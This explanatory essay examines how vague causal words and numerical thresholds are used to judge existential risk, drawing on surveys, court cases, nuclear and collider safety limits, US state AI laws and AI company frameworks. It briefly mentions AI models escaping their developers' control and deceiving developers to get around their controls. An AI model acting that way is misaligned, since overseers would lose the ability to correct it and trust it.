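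People often use "enabler" for something that makes an outcome possible while someone else brings it about. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to enabling technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) gives the example of a burglar who walks in because you forgot to close your door. You have enabled the burglary, but it would be wrong to call you its actual cause. How much you raised the chance of a burglary is a separate question. The open door made all the difference if the burglar would otherwise have gone home, but it may have made none if he had a crowbar.

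"Threat multiplier" became a common description of climate change after 2007, when a board of retired American generals and admirals used it in a report for the research organisation CNA. They meant that droughts, floods and food shortages would worsen instability in places that were already volatile. Taken literally, the phrase means that climate change multiplies other threats, but it doesn't specify by how much. The multiplier could be as small as 1.01, and even a large one adds little to a tiny threat. The phrase also suggests that climate change is harmless where there is no other threat, which the speaker may not believe.

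### A catalyst in the chemist's sense

In 2014 the same board decided that "threat multiplier" was too weak, and said it expected the effects of climate change in many areas to be "catalysts for instability and conflict". The board evidently meant that climate change could set off conflicts as well as worsen them. To a chemist, though, "catalyst" could be the weaker word, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction without changing its end result. Hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen by itself. A pinch of manganese dioxide makes this happen in moments, but the amount of oxygen produced is the same.

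Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe every year, for ever, and T doubles it to 0.2%. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

> 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Horizon | Without T | With T | Risk increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 points |
| 700 years | 50.4% | 75.4% | 25.0 points |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | over 99.999% | less than 0.01 points |

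The amount T adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on the length of the period considered. It grows for periods up to about 700 years, then shrinks to almost nothing. Over a century, T nearly doubles the risk. Over ten thousand years, it hardly affects whether a catastrophe happens, but it cuts the average wait for one from a thousand years to five hundred. Marta, thinking of this century, and Joel, thinking of the next ten thousand years, can both call T a catalyst, even though she believes it has made a catastrophe much likelier and he believes it has only made one come sooner.

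Joel shouldn't conclude that T is harmless, because five hundred years of human history is a great deal to lose. Similarly, smoking doesn't raise anyone's chance of dying within 150 years, which is already practically 100%, but nobody would call smoking safe for that reason.

His reasoning also requires the danger to last forever. If humanity learns to control its weapons after a century and the yearly risk falls to zero, the chance of catastrophe stays at 18.1% with T and 9.5% without it, however long we wait. A technology that speeds up everything, including the search for safety, would be closer to the chemical case. If it doubled the yearly risk but got humanity through the dangerous period in 50 years instead of 100, the total risk would be 9.5% with or without it.

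Even in chemistry, a catalyst can determine which product forms when the same ingredients can react in more than one way. Carbon monoxide and hydrogen yield mostly methane over nickel, but methanol over a suitable copper catalyst. Rivalry between two states might end in a treaty or a war, and a technology that speeds up only the path to war makes war more likely. So a technology described as a catalyst, even in the chemist's sense, could raise the risk a lot, a little or not at all.

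### What people hear

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

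Kent questioned only a few colleagues, and did so after the event, so this was not a proper experiment. But their job was to choose such phrases, and they had all agreed to this one. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Readers also disagree about causal words. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals, none of them reporting a randomised trial. Two reviewers independently rated how strongly the main sentence in each abstract implied causation, on a four-point scale from "none" to "strong". They gave the same rating in only 35.1% of cases, despite training and written guidance.

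Reviewers also rated individual words. Of 47 reviewers, 26 thought that "associate", which researchers often choose to avoid claiming a cause, had at least some causal meaning. They came close to consensus only on "cause". "Contribute" ranked 20th out of 67 words for causal strength, ten places below "due" and five above "risk factor". The ratings measure whether a word implies a cause, not how large an effect. Readers could all agree that "contribute" is causal and still not know whether it means an increase of a tenth of a percentage point or ten points.

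In 44.5% of the 400 abstracts that recommended some action, the advice implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the result did. Someone who calls AI a mere contributor to existential risk and then demands a ban does much the same, because the ban makes sense only if removing AI would lower the risk by a worthwhile amount.

In *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, Beller and Gerstenberg (2025) tested how people choose between such words. They showed 62 people 30 animations of two balls and a gate, and asked whether ball A had caused, enabled, or affected ball B's passage through the gate, or made no difference to it. When A struck a resting B and sent it through, most people chose "caused". When A knocked away a box that was blocking B's path, most chose "enabled".

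One of the animations is close to the chemist's idea of a catalyst. B is already rolling towards the gate when A comes up from behind and speeds it up. The most common answer was that A made no difference to B's going through, although a substantial minority said that A had affected it. In another, A presses a button that opens a door for B, but a third ball would have pressed it a moment later, so B would have got through without A. The most common answer was still "enabled", and only about 20% chose "made no difference". People will apparently call something an enabler even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

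In another experiment, 53 people rated how acceptable various sentences were on a seven-point scale. Sentences such as "The dry weather caused the wild fire, but it didn't enable it" scored 2.98 on average. When the two verbs were swapped, the average was 4.75. This suggests that causing something includes enabling it, so a speaker who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe can truthfully call it an enabler. Listeners, however, expect speakers to use the most informative word they can. Beller and Gerstenberg told 50 people that somebody had used "enabled" to describe one of two animations, and asked them which one it was. They strongly favoured the one with the box over the one with the direct hit. An audience may likewise take "AI is an enabler" to mean that AI would not be the cause. The parallel is loose, since the balls had already gone through the gate and an existential catastrophe is only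 a possibility, but it suggests that a milder word can mislead people even when it is accurate.

### Surveys and forecasts

Asking for a number doesn't remove the problem if the question contains a causal word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The first asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a limit of 100 years to the first. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

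Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Chance may explain this. Different people answered each question, and if many chose round numbers, a few answers could move the median from 5% to 10%. Describing a particular path to disaster may also make it easier to imagine.

AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that the result is robust. All the respondents also answered a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the four versions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. That is robust enough for Marta, whose θ is a tenth of a percentage point. A risk increase of 5 points would only equal Joel's threshold, but one of 10 points would be well above it. The survey can't settle the matter for him anyway, because it had no question about how likely extinction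 would be without AI.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the framing of the whole survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that he had declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. The three extinction questions don't state that assumption, though the rest of the survey might have encouraged respondents to make it.

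Later surveys have put similar questions to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 40–60% before an event at Harvard. The organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from ranges. The audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, so nobody can tell how much of the gap from the 2023 survey is due to the wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first of the 2023 questions to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers who answered the same question were much further apart, so differences in wording can't account for all the disagreement among them.

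Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI that range from less than 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

The phrase "due to" can also leave a difference unstated. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The combined forecast of 415 people is 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%. The series counts a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years as a global catastrophe, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

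Suppose that during a crisis a faulty AI system reports an attack that isn't happening. Generals believe it and launch their missiles, and a billion people die. If "due to" means "mainly caused by", a judge might blame the nuclear weapons or the generals. If it means "would not have happened without", the catastrophe was due to nuclear weapons and, provided the generals would not otherwise have launched, also to the AI failure. A forecaster might think that, if there is a catastrophe, AI failure has a 20% chance of being its main cause and another 20% chance of being a lesser but necessary one. She should then put the chance that the catastrophe is due to AI failure at 20% under the first meaning and 40% under the second.

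The choice of rule also affects how forecasts can be combined. The same series includes questions about nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and nanotechnology. If every catastrophe is assigned one main cause, the probabilities for the different causes can't add up to more than 100%. Under the second rule they can, because a catastrophe with several causes counts once for each. Anyone who adds up such forecasts, or subtracts them from the total to estimate the risk from unknown dangers, needs to know which rule the forecasters used.

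### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. He discusses William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being first north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once we ask about those positions instead of whether he "goes round" the squirrel, no disagreement remains.

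To apply Chalmers's test, we stop using the word that may be causing the trouble and look for a sentence on which the two sides still disagree. We also check that this disagreement was part of the original dispute. If we find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If we can't, it was probably verbal.

Suppose Marta calls climate change an existential risk, while Joel and Priya call it only a contributor. We then ask all three to drop these and similar labels and instead estimate the chance of existential catastrophe this century, both with the warming they expect and without it.

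Marta and Joel both put the chance of catastrophe at 7% with the warming and 5% without it, and both attribute the increase mostly to wars over food and water. Their dispute was therefore about what to call an increase of two percentage points. Priya's estimates are 15% and 5%. She had sided with Joel in calling climate change a contributor because she doesn't think the heat itself would kill everyone, and she reserves "existential risk" for things that could. The test shows that Joel agrees with Marta about the size of the risk and differs from Priya by eight percentage points. If he accepted Priya's numbers, he would call climate change an existential risk himself.

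The replacement words have to be clearer than the ones we forbid. If Joel's 7% were for the next thousand years, he and Marta would still disagree without knowing it, and we would have to forbid "chance" until each had said what period they meant. Some disagreements remain however many words we forbid. Marta may think that two percentage points justify spending a tenth of the world's income on preventing warming, and Joel may not. They could then be disagreeing about what we ought to do, and Chalmers suspects that the moral "ought" may be impossible to replace with anything more basic.

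### In defence of vague words

After the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia, Kent drew up a chart that gave numbers to the phrases in intelligence estimates. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. Some of his colleagues resisted, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent, somewhat unkindly, called them the poets. They thought a writer who lacks the evidence for "probably" may still want to convey something by "may well". The worry about bogus precision also applies to existential risk, where Clare warned that more research might change some of his own probabilities tenfold. A figure of 0.38 percentage points looks like a measurement, and a reader may remember it after forgetting the invented numbers it came from.

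Kent's chart suggests giving a range, since every phrase on it stood for one. "Between 0.1 and 10 percentage points" is not falsely precise, and it still gives Joel more information than "contributor" does. Kent also wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Someone who says that T might cause an existential catastrophe, and adds that nobody can yet put odds on it, is being vague without misleading anyone. Kent did concede to the poets that many readers are poets too, and may not take in a carefully chosen number.

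Vague words also let people act together. In 2023, the heads of the three main AI companies and many leading researchers signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. *Taking control* (2023) quotes the statement in full. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that several hundred AI researchers signed, although the statement doesn't mention loss of control. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could someone who feared that AI would escape human control. Neither had to give a probability. Fewer people would surely have signed if the statement had said that AI adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction. The legal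 scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an incompletely theorised agreement, and thinks that societies often depend on it.

The same vagueness can protect a claim from criticism. Haber and colleagues complain that medical papers that hint at a cause without asserting one are harder to hold to the standards of causal research. A forecaster who says only that T is a catalyst can't easily turn out to be wrong. Agreement of this kind also gives little help to anyone dividing a budget. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Someone who accepted his figures could sign a statement that puts AI "alongside" both whether they thought AI as dangerous as engineered pandemics or only as dangerous as nuclear war, though the first risk is more than thirty times the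 second.

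## Thresholds that courts, regulators and AI policy have set

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much risk is enough, and some have given numbers. Unlike people who sign a joint statement, they can't leave the size of a risk open when they must decide whether a factory has to compensate a dead worker's family or set a legal limit for a poison. Few of them were considering human extinction. Some were deciding whether a substance is dangerous at all, others who should pay for an injury, and others how much danger the public should accept. Using one of their numbers for θ is justified only if the reason behind it also applies to existential risk.

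### Evidence that something can cause harm

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups chemicals, foods, jobs and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. Group 1 is for those that cause cancer in humans, and Group 3 is for those where the evidence is too weak to tell. IARC's *Preamble*, which explains the method, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the estimated probability of cancer at some level of exposure. The title of IARC's reports blurred this distinction by referring to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, when, according to IARC's *Preamble 2019* (2019), it changed to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

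IARC puts both tobacco smoke and processed meat in Group 1. Smoking makes lung cancer many times more likely, whereas IARC estimated in 2015 that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the chance of bowel cancer by about 18%. The agency ignores this difference because a weak hazard can still do a lot of harm if many people are exposed to it, and for many populations nobody knows the level of exposure.

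An IARC-style label for existential risk would set the threshold θ at zero, as Bostrom did when he counted the first atomic test. It would still be harder to qualify for than Bostrom's, because he required only some subjective probability of disaster and IARC requires evidence. The best evidence for Group 1 comes from studies of people who got cancer. There are no past human extinctions to study, so the nearest substitute is the extinction of other species. Asteroids would rank high on that evidence, since one probably killed off the dinosaurs. But ranking risks by strength of evidence could easily reverse their ranking by probability, since Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from AI.

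### More than doubling the risk

American courts hearing lawsuits over illnesses have to decide whether the defendant's product caused them. In the Ninth Circuit case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. The background rate of limb reduction defects is about one per thousand births. The court wanted evidence that the rate among children whose mothers had taken Bendectin was more than twice that, or over two per thousand.

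The factor of two comes from the standard of proof. A plaintiff in a civil case must show that a claim is more likely than not. If a drug exactly doubles the rate of a defect, half the affected children who were exposed to it would have had the defect anyway, so the share attributable to the drug is 50%. Any larger increase raises that share above 50% and meets the standard. In general, for a standard of proof s, the drug must multiply the rate by more than 1/(1 − s), so a court that demanded 95% certainty would require more than a twentyfold increase.

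Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, which lists decisions on this kind of argument, also quotes a later California case about the diabetes drug Actos. Studies had found that people who took Actos developed bladder cancer at 2.54 to 6.97 times the usual rate. By the same arithmetic, the drug accounted for 61% to 86% of their cases.

The Bendectin court left some room for ratios below two. In its hypothetical study, smokers' babies had some defect at 1.5 times the general rate, and drinkers' babies at 1.8 times. A mother who smoked but never drank could object that the general rate already includes harm from alcohol. If she compared only women who didn't drink, the baseline would fall and the ratio for smoking might rise above two. The maker of a dangerous technology, by contrast, has an incentive to keep every other dangerous technology in the baseline.

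Under the doubling test, T counts as an existential risk if it would more likely than not be to blame for a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The factor of two depends entirely on the standard of proof in civil courts, which could not hold a trial after human extinction. Someone deciding whether to build T has no reason to ignore its danger until it exceeds that of everything else combined.

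### An increase of 18%

In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court rejected the doubling test. New Law Journal reports that Greif wanted Enid Costello's side to have to show that the company had at least doubled her risk of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Costello, who died of the disease, had breathed small amounts of asbestos at Greif's factory, as well as the traces that everybody in the area breathed. The trial judge found that the background exposure gave her a risk of 24 in a million and that the factory raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%.

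The judges relied on a special rule from the 2002 case *Fairchild*. According to the court's summary for the companion case, the UK Supreme Court's *Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore* (2011), a defendant who wrongly exposes someone to asbestos is liable if the exposure "materially" increased the risk of mesothelioma and the disease then develops. Each such defendant is liable for the whole of the damage. On the reasoning in the Bendectin case, there was only about a 15% chance that Greif's asbestos caused Costello's death, but Greif still had to pay in full.

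The court left each trial judge to decide whether an exposure was too small to count, and did not set 18% as the minimum. In absolute terms, the 18% increase in Costello's case was just over four in a million.

The *Fairchild* rule exists because doctors can't tell which exposure started the disease. A worker might have had ten negligent employers, none of whom doubled the risk, and under the ordinary test all ten would escape liability. Existential risk can have the same structure. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to a baseline of 5%, together they double the risk, though none comes close to doubling it alone. A "material increase" test would at least not excuse all of them. But the rule was a concession to victims who could otherwise never win, and holding an employer liable for a death doesn't establish that its factory is a deadly danger to the public.

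### Between one in a billion and one in a thousand

Regulators have to act before anyone is hurt, so they usually ask how large the risk is. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration tried to cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) because the agency had not first shown that the old one left workers facing a significant risk. Justice Stevens reasoned in the leading opinion that "safe" can't mean free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe.

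Stevens then gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he said, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes that contain benzene is. The second figure is a million times the first, and Stevens left the agency to draw the line somewhere between them. He didn't want the requirement to become a "mathematical straitjacket".

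The two examples also cover different amounts of exposure, since one is a single drink and the other is a habit. Someone who has five drinks of that water a day for fifty years has about 91,000 drinks, for a lifetime risk of roughly one in 11,000. That is well inside the gap, so the safety of water that is clearly safe for a single drink becomes debatable when the risk is added up over a lifetime.

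Justice Marshall, in dissent, objected that an agency often can't estimate a risk when the science is new, and that the ruling left workers to bear the uncertainty. In 1985, the Labor Secretary found that there was not enough evidence that dust in cottonseed mills posed a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce. Yet according to the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect, similar to that of the dust in cotton textile mills. IARC can name a hazard without knowing how much harm it does, but under the benzene decision the agency could not regulate one on that basis.

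Marta's θ, a tenth of a percentage point, happens to equal Stevens's one in a thousand, but Stevens was thinking of the risk to a worker. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies means eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million. Stevens's one-in-a-billion example is therefore much less obviously negligible when the risk is to all of humanity.

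### A tenth of one percent

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the lives and health of people nearby, and it defined "significant" with two numerical objectives, which it still quotes in full. For an average person near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents that Americans face. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

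These limits are ratios, so they loosen as other dangers grow. They are far stricter than a doubling test because they allow a ratio of only 1.001. The NRC notes that the policy, which sets safety goals, was never a regulation, although it influenced many that followed. A plant that narrowly misses a goal is not necessarily dangerous.

The objectives limit the risk to each individual, whether people would die separately or all at once. Suppose other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, so the objective allows an annual risk of one in two million. If a danger gave each of the world's eight billion people this risk separately, it would kill about 4,000 people a year. Another danger could pose the same risk to each person through a one-in-two-million chance each year of killing everyone. Both meet the objective, but anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations makes the second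 one worse will want a lower limit for it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

One limit does concern the end of the world, if the story behind it is true. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories. By her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* credits her article with bringing the idea to the public.

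The details are uncertain. Physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) gives the limit as three in a million, which matches the usual quotation from Buck. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth of that. In Buck's account, Compton also says that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any chance of doing so.

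No known calculation produced such a number, either. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the report on the question, and it stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. They concluded that the reaction would not spread. They mentioned a "distant probability" that it might behave in a more complicated way, but Kent found no basis in the report for calculating the odds.

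Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, explained the figure in two different ways. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, when Kent asked him through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected the article in print. This is some evidence, but people leave mistakes in magazines uncorrected for many reasons.

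If Compton said this and meant it, he would have been accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and the chance of killing them all was three in a million. He would have accepted that risk for a weapon he thought might decide the war, and would presumably have accepted less for a peacetime experiment. Because his limit applied to a risk taken for a large benefit, it gives little guidance on which technologies should be called existential risks.

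### Particle colliders

Kent's main subject is a peacetime experiment, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Before it opened, some people worried that its collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves until they had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two teams also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars do not keep turning into strange matter. The teams used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the chance of disaster.

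One team's main upper bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. The team called this safe and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that the bound doesn't support the second claim. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%. The other team first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the paper, the team dropped the phrase and declined to decide what an acceptable limit would be.

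Kent multiplies the bounds by the six billion people then alive. One in 50 million becomes 120 expected deaths, and the second team's most cautious revised bound, one in 100,000, becomes 60,000. He doubts that Brookhaven would have received permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the first team called the multiplication "absurd", which is understandable, since a bound is not an estimate and the true risk was probably zero. Kent accepts this but asks whether the bound alone would be reassuring enough. To answer that, we have to ask whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was as high as the bound.

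Kent derives a stricter limit from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group below one in a million per year. He assumes such an accident would kill about five people. Killing six billion is over a billion times worse, so he argues the limit should be over a billion times lower, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He then counts future people. If ten billion people live at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁷ of them. That is ten million times the number alive at any one time, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

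Kent takes most seriously the objection that his limits ignore benefits. He replies that benefits might justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and that the physicists had said it was negligible. Other critics complained that no human activity could meet such limits. Kent answers that more research before the experiment could have tightened the bounds a great deal. He may be right, but no research could establish a bound as low as 10⁻²², because the chance of a mistake in the research itself would always be far greater.

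Some people also object that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per year. Over ten years, the first team's main bound would pass this test, and the second team's most cautious bound would fail it by a factor of a hundred. But the asteroid risk doesn't make other risks more acceptable, and a thousand experiments that each passed the test could together pose a far larger risk than the asteroid does.

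Kent wanted governments to agree on limits before the next such dispute, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes a similar proposal by the judge Richard Posner, who suggested that Congress create a board to review research in areas such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that posed an "undue risk to human survival". It would have to work out what level of risk was "undue", whereas Kent wanted that number settled in advance.

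### One scale for all of them

To make the figures easier to compare, the table expresses each as an increase in existential risk over a century. It assumes a baseline of 5%, the figure Marta and Joel used for engineered pathogens, and multiplies yearly limits by 100.

| Source of the figure | Equivalent risk increase |
|---|---|
| Bendectin case: more than double | More than 5 points |
| Asbestos case: 18% was enough | 0.9 points |
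| Benzene decision: plausibly significant | 0.1 points |
| Nuclear safety goal: 0.1% of other risks | 0.005 points |
| Compton's reported limit | 0.0003 points |
| Benzene decision: clearly insignificant | 0.0000001 points |
| Adrian Kent, counting only people alive now | 10⁻¹¹ points |
| Adrian Kent, counting future people | 10⁻¹⁸ points |

The largest figure is five billion billion times the smallest, partly because the courts were deciding who should pay for harm that had already happened, while the nuclear regulator and Kent were deciding what danger people may impose on others. Marta and Joel think engineered pathogens add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, which is more than every figure except the first. Joel sets θ at five percentage points, which in effect requires the chance of catastrophe to double.

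### State laws on AI

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

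The law's severity threshold is exact, and far below extinction. Its causal threshold uses the word "material" twice, first for how probable the harm is and then for how large a part the model plays in it, and gives no number for either. The law doesn't settle whether it is enough for a model to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the main cause of a disaster, or an even chance of being a minor cause. The English judges accepted an 18% increase in risk as material, but a California court would not be bound by that.

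The law partly defines the baseline by excluding the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore discount the risk from dangerous information that is in a library book, but not from information available only from a rival's chatbot.

The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* quotes the law as requiring that the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*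 (2026) reports that she signed amendments in March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is almost word for word the same as California's. It replaces "enabled" with "contribute" and is no more specific about probability.

The missing number could matter in practice. Both laws require a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California allows 15 days for the report and New York allows 72 hours. New York's law also lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, so developers could dispute the cases of joint causation that "materially contribute" seems designed to cover. The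 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since passed its own law.

California and New York leave much of the decision about thresholds to the companies. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds at capabilities that enable "meaningful increases in risk of severe harms", defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company tracks a risk only if it is "net new". In biology, the company compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as other companies release capable models. However,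 OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided doing so doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk.

OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard very vague and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

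Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It added another, Anthropic says, for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, devotes more space to regular risk reports and industry-wide recommendations, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

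Google DeepMind and Meta have described their risk thresholds without attaching probabilities to them. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies a test of expected loss, which is whether a model gives people enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and its second level for one that gives "significant uplift" but not enough to carry the scenario out.

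The words do not form a ladder from weak to strong. Suppose a group of terrorists has some chance of making a deadly virus without a given AI model. These are plausible readings of the three main phrases:

| What the model changes | Materially contributes | Significantly helps | Uniquely enables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it replaces a hired expert, and the chance stays at 5% | Arguably | No | No |
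| The chance rises from 5% to 5.9% | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| The chance rises from 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
| The chance rises from zero to 0.1% | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

"Uniquely enable" sounds like the most demanding standard because it requires an attributable share of 100%, meaning that the risk would be zero without the model. But a model can meet it by raising the risk from zero to a tenth of a percentage point, and fail it after adding ten points to a risk that already existed. The standard also stops applying once a second model can do the same thing, because neither is then unique.

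Companies also place the burden of proof differently from the benzene decision, which required the American safety agency to show that a risk was significant before it could act. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Treating a threshold as reached until someone shows otherwise is more cautious, and it suits a danger that nobody has measured. But nobody can rule anything out completely, so this test also needs a number for how sure a company must be. A company that has to be 99% sure will rule out far more than one that has to be 99.99% sure.

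Even an exact capability threshold would not determine how much a model raises existential risk. The model that raises the terrorists' chance of making the virus from 5% to 15% adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, a tenth of Marta's θ, if there is a 10% chance that such a group tries this century and a 1% chance that the virus would end humanity. If a group is certain to try and the virus has a 10% chance of ending humanity, the same model adds 1 percentage point.

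## Where a line could be drawn

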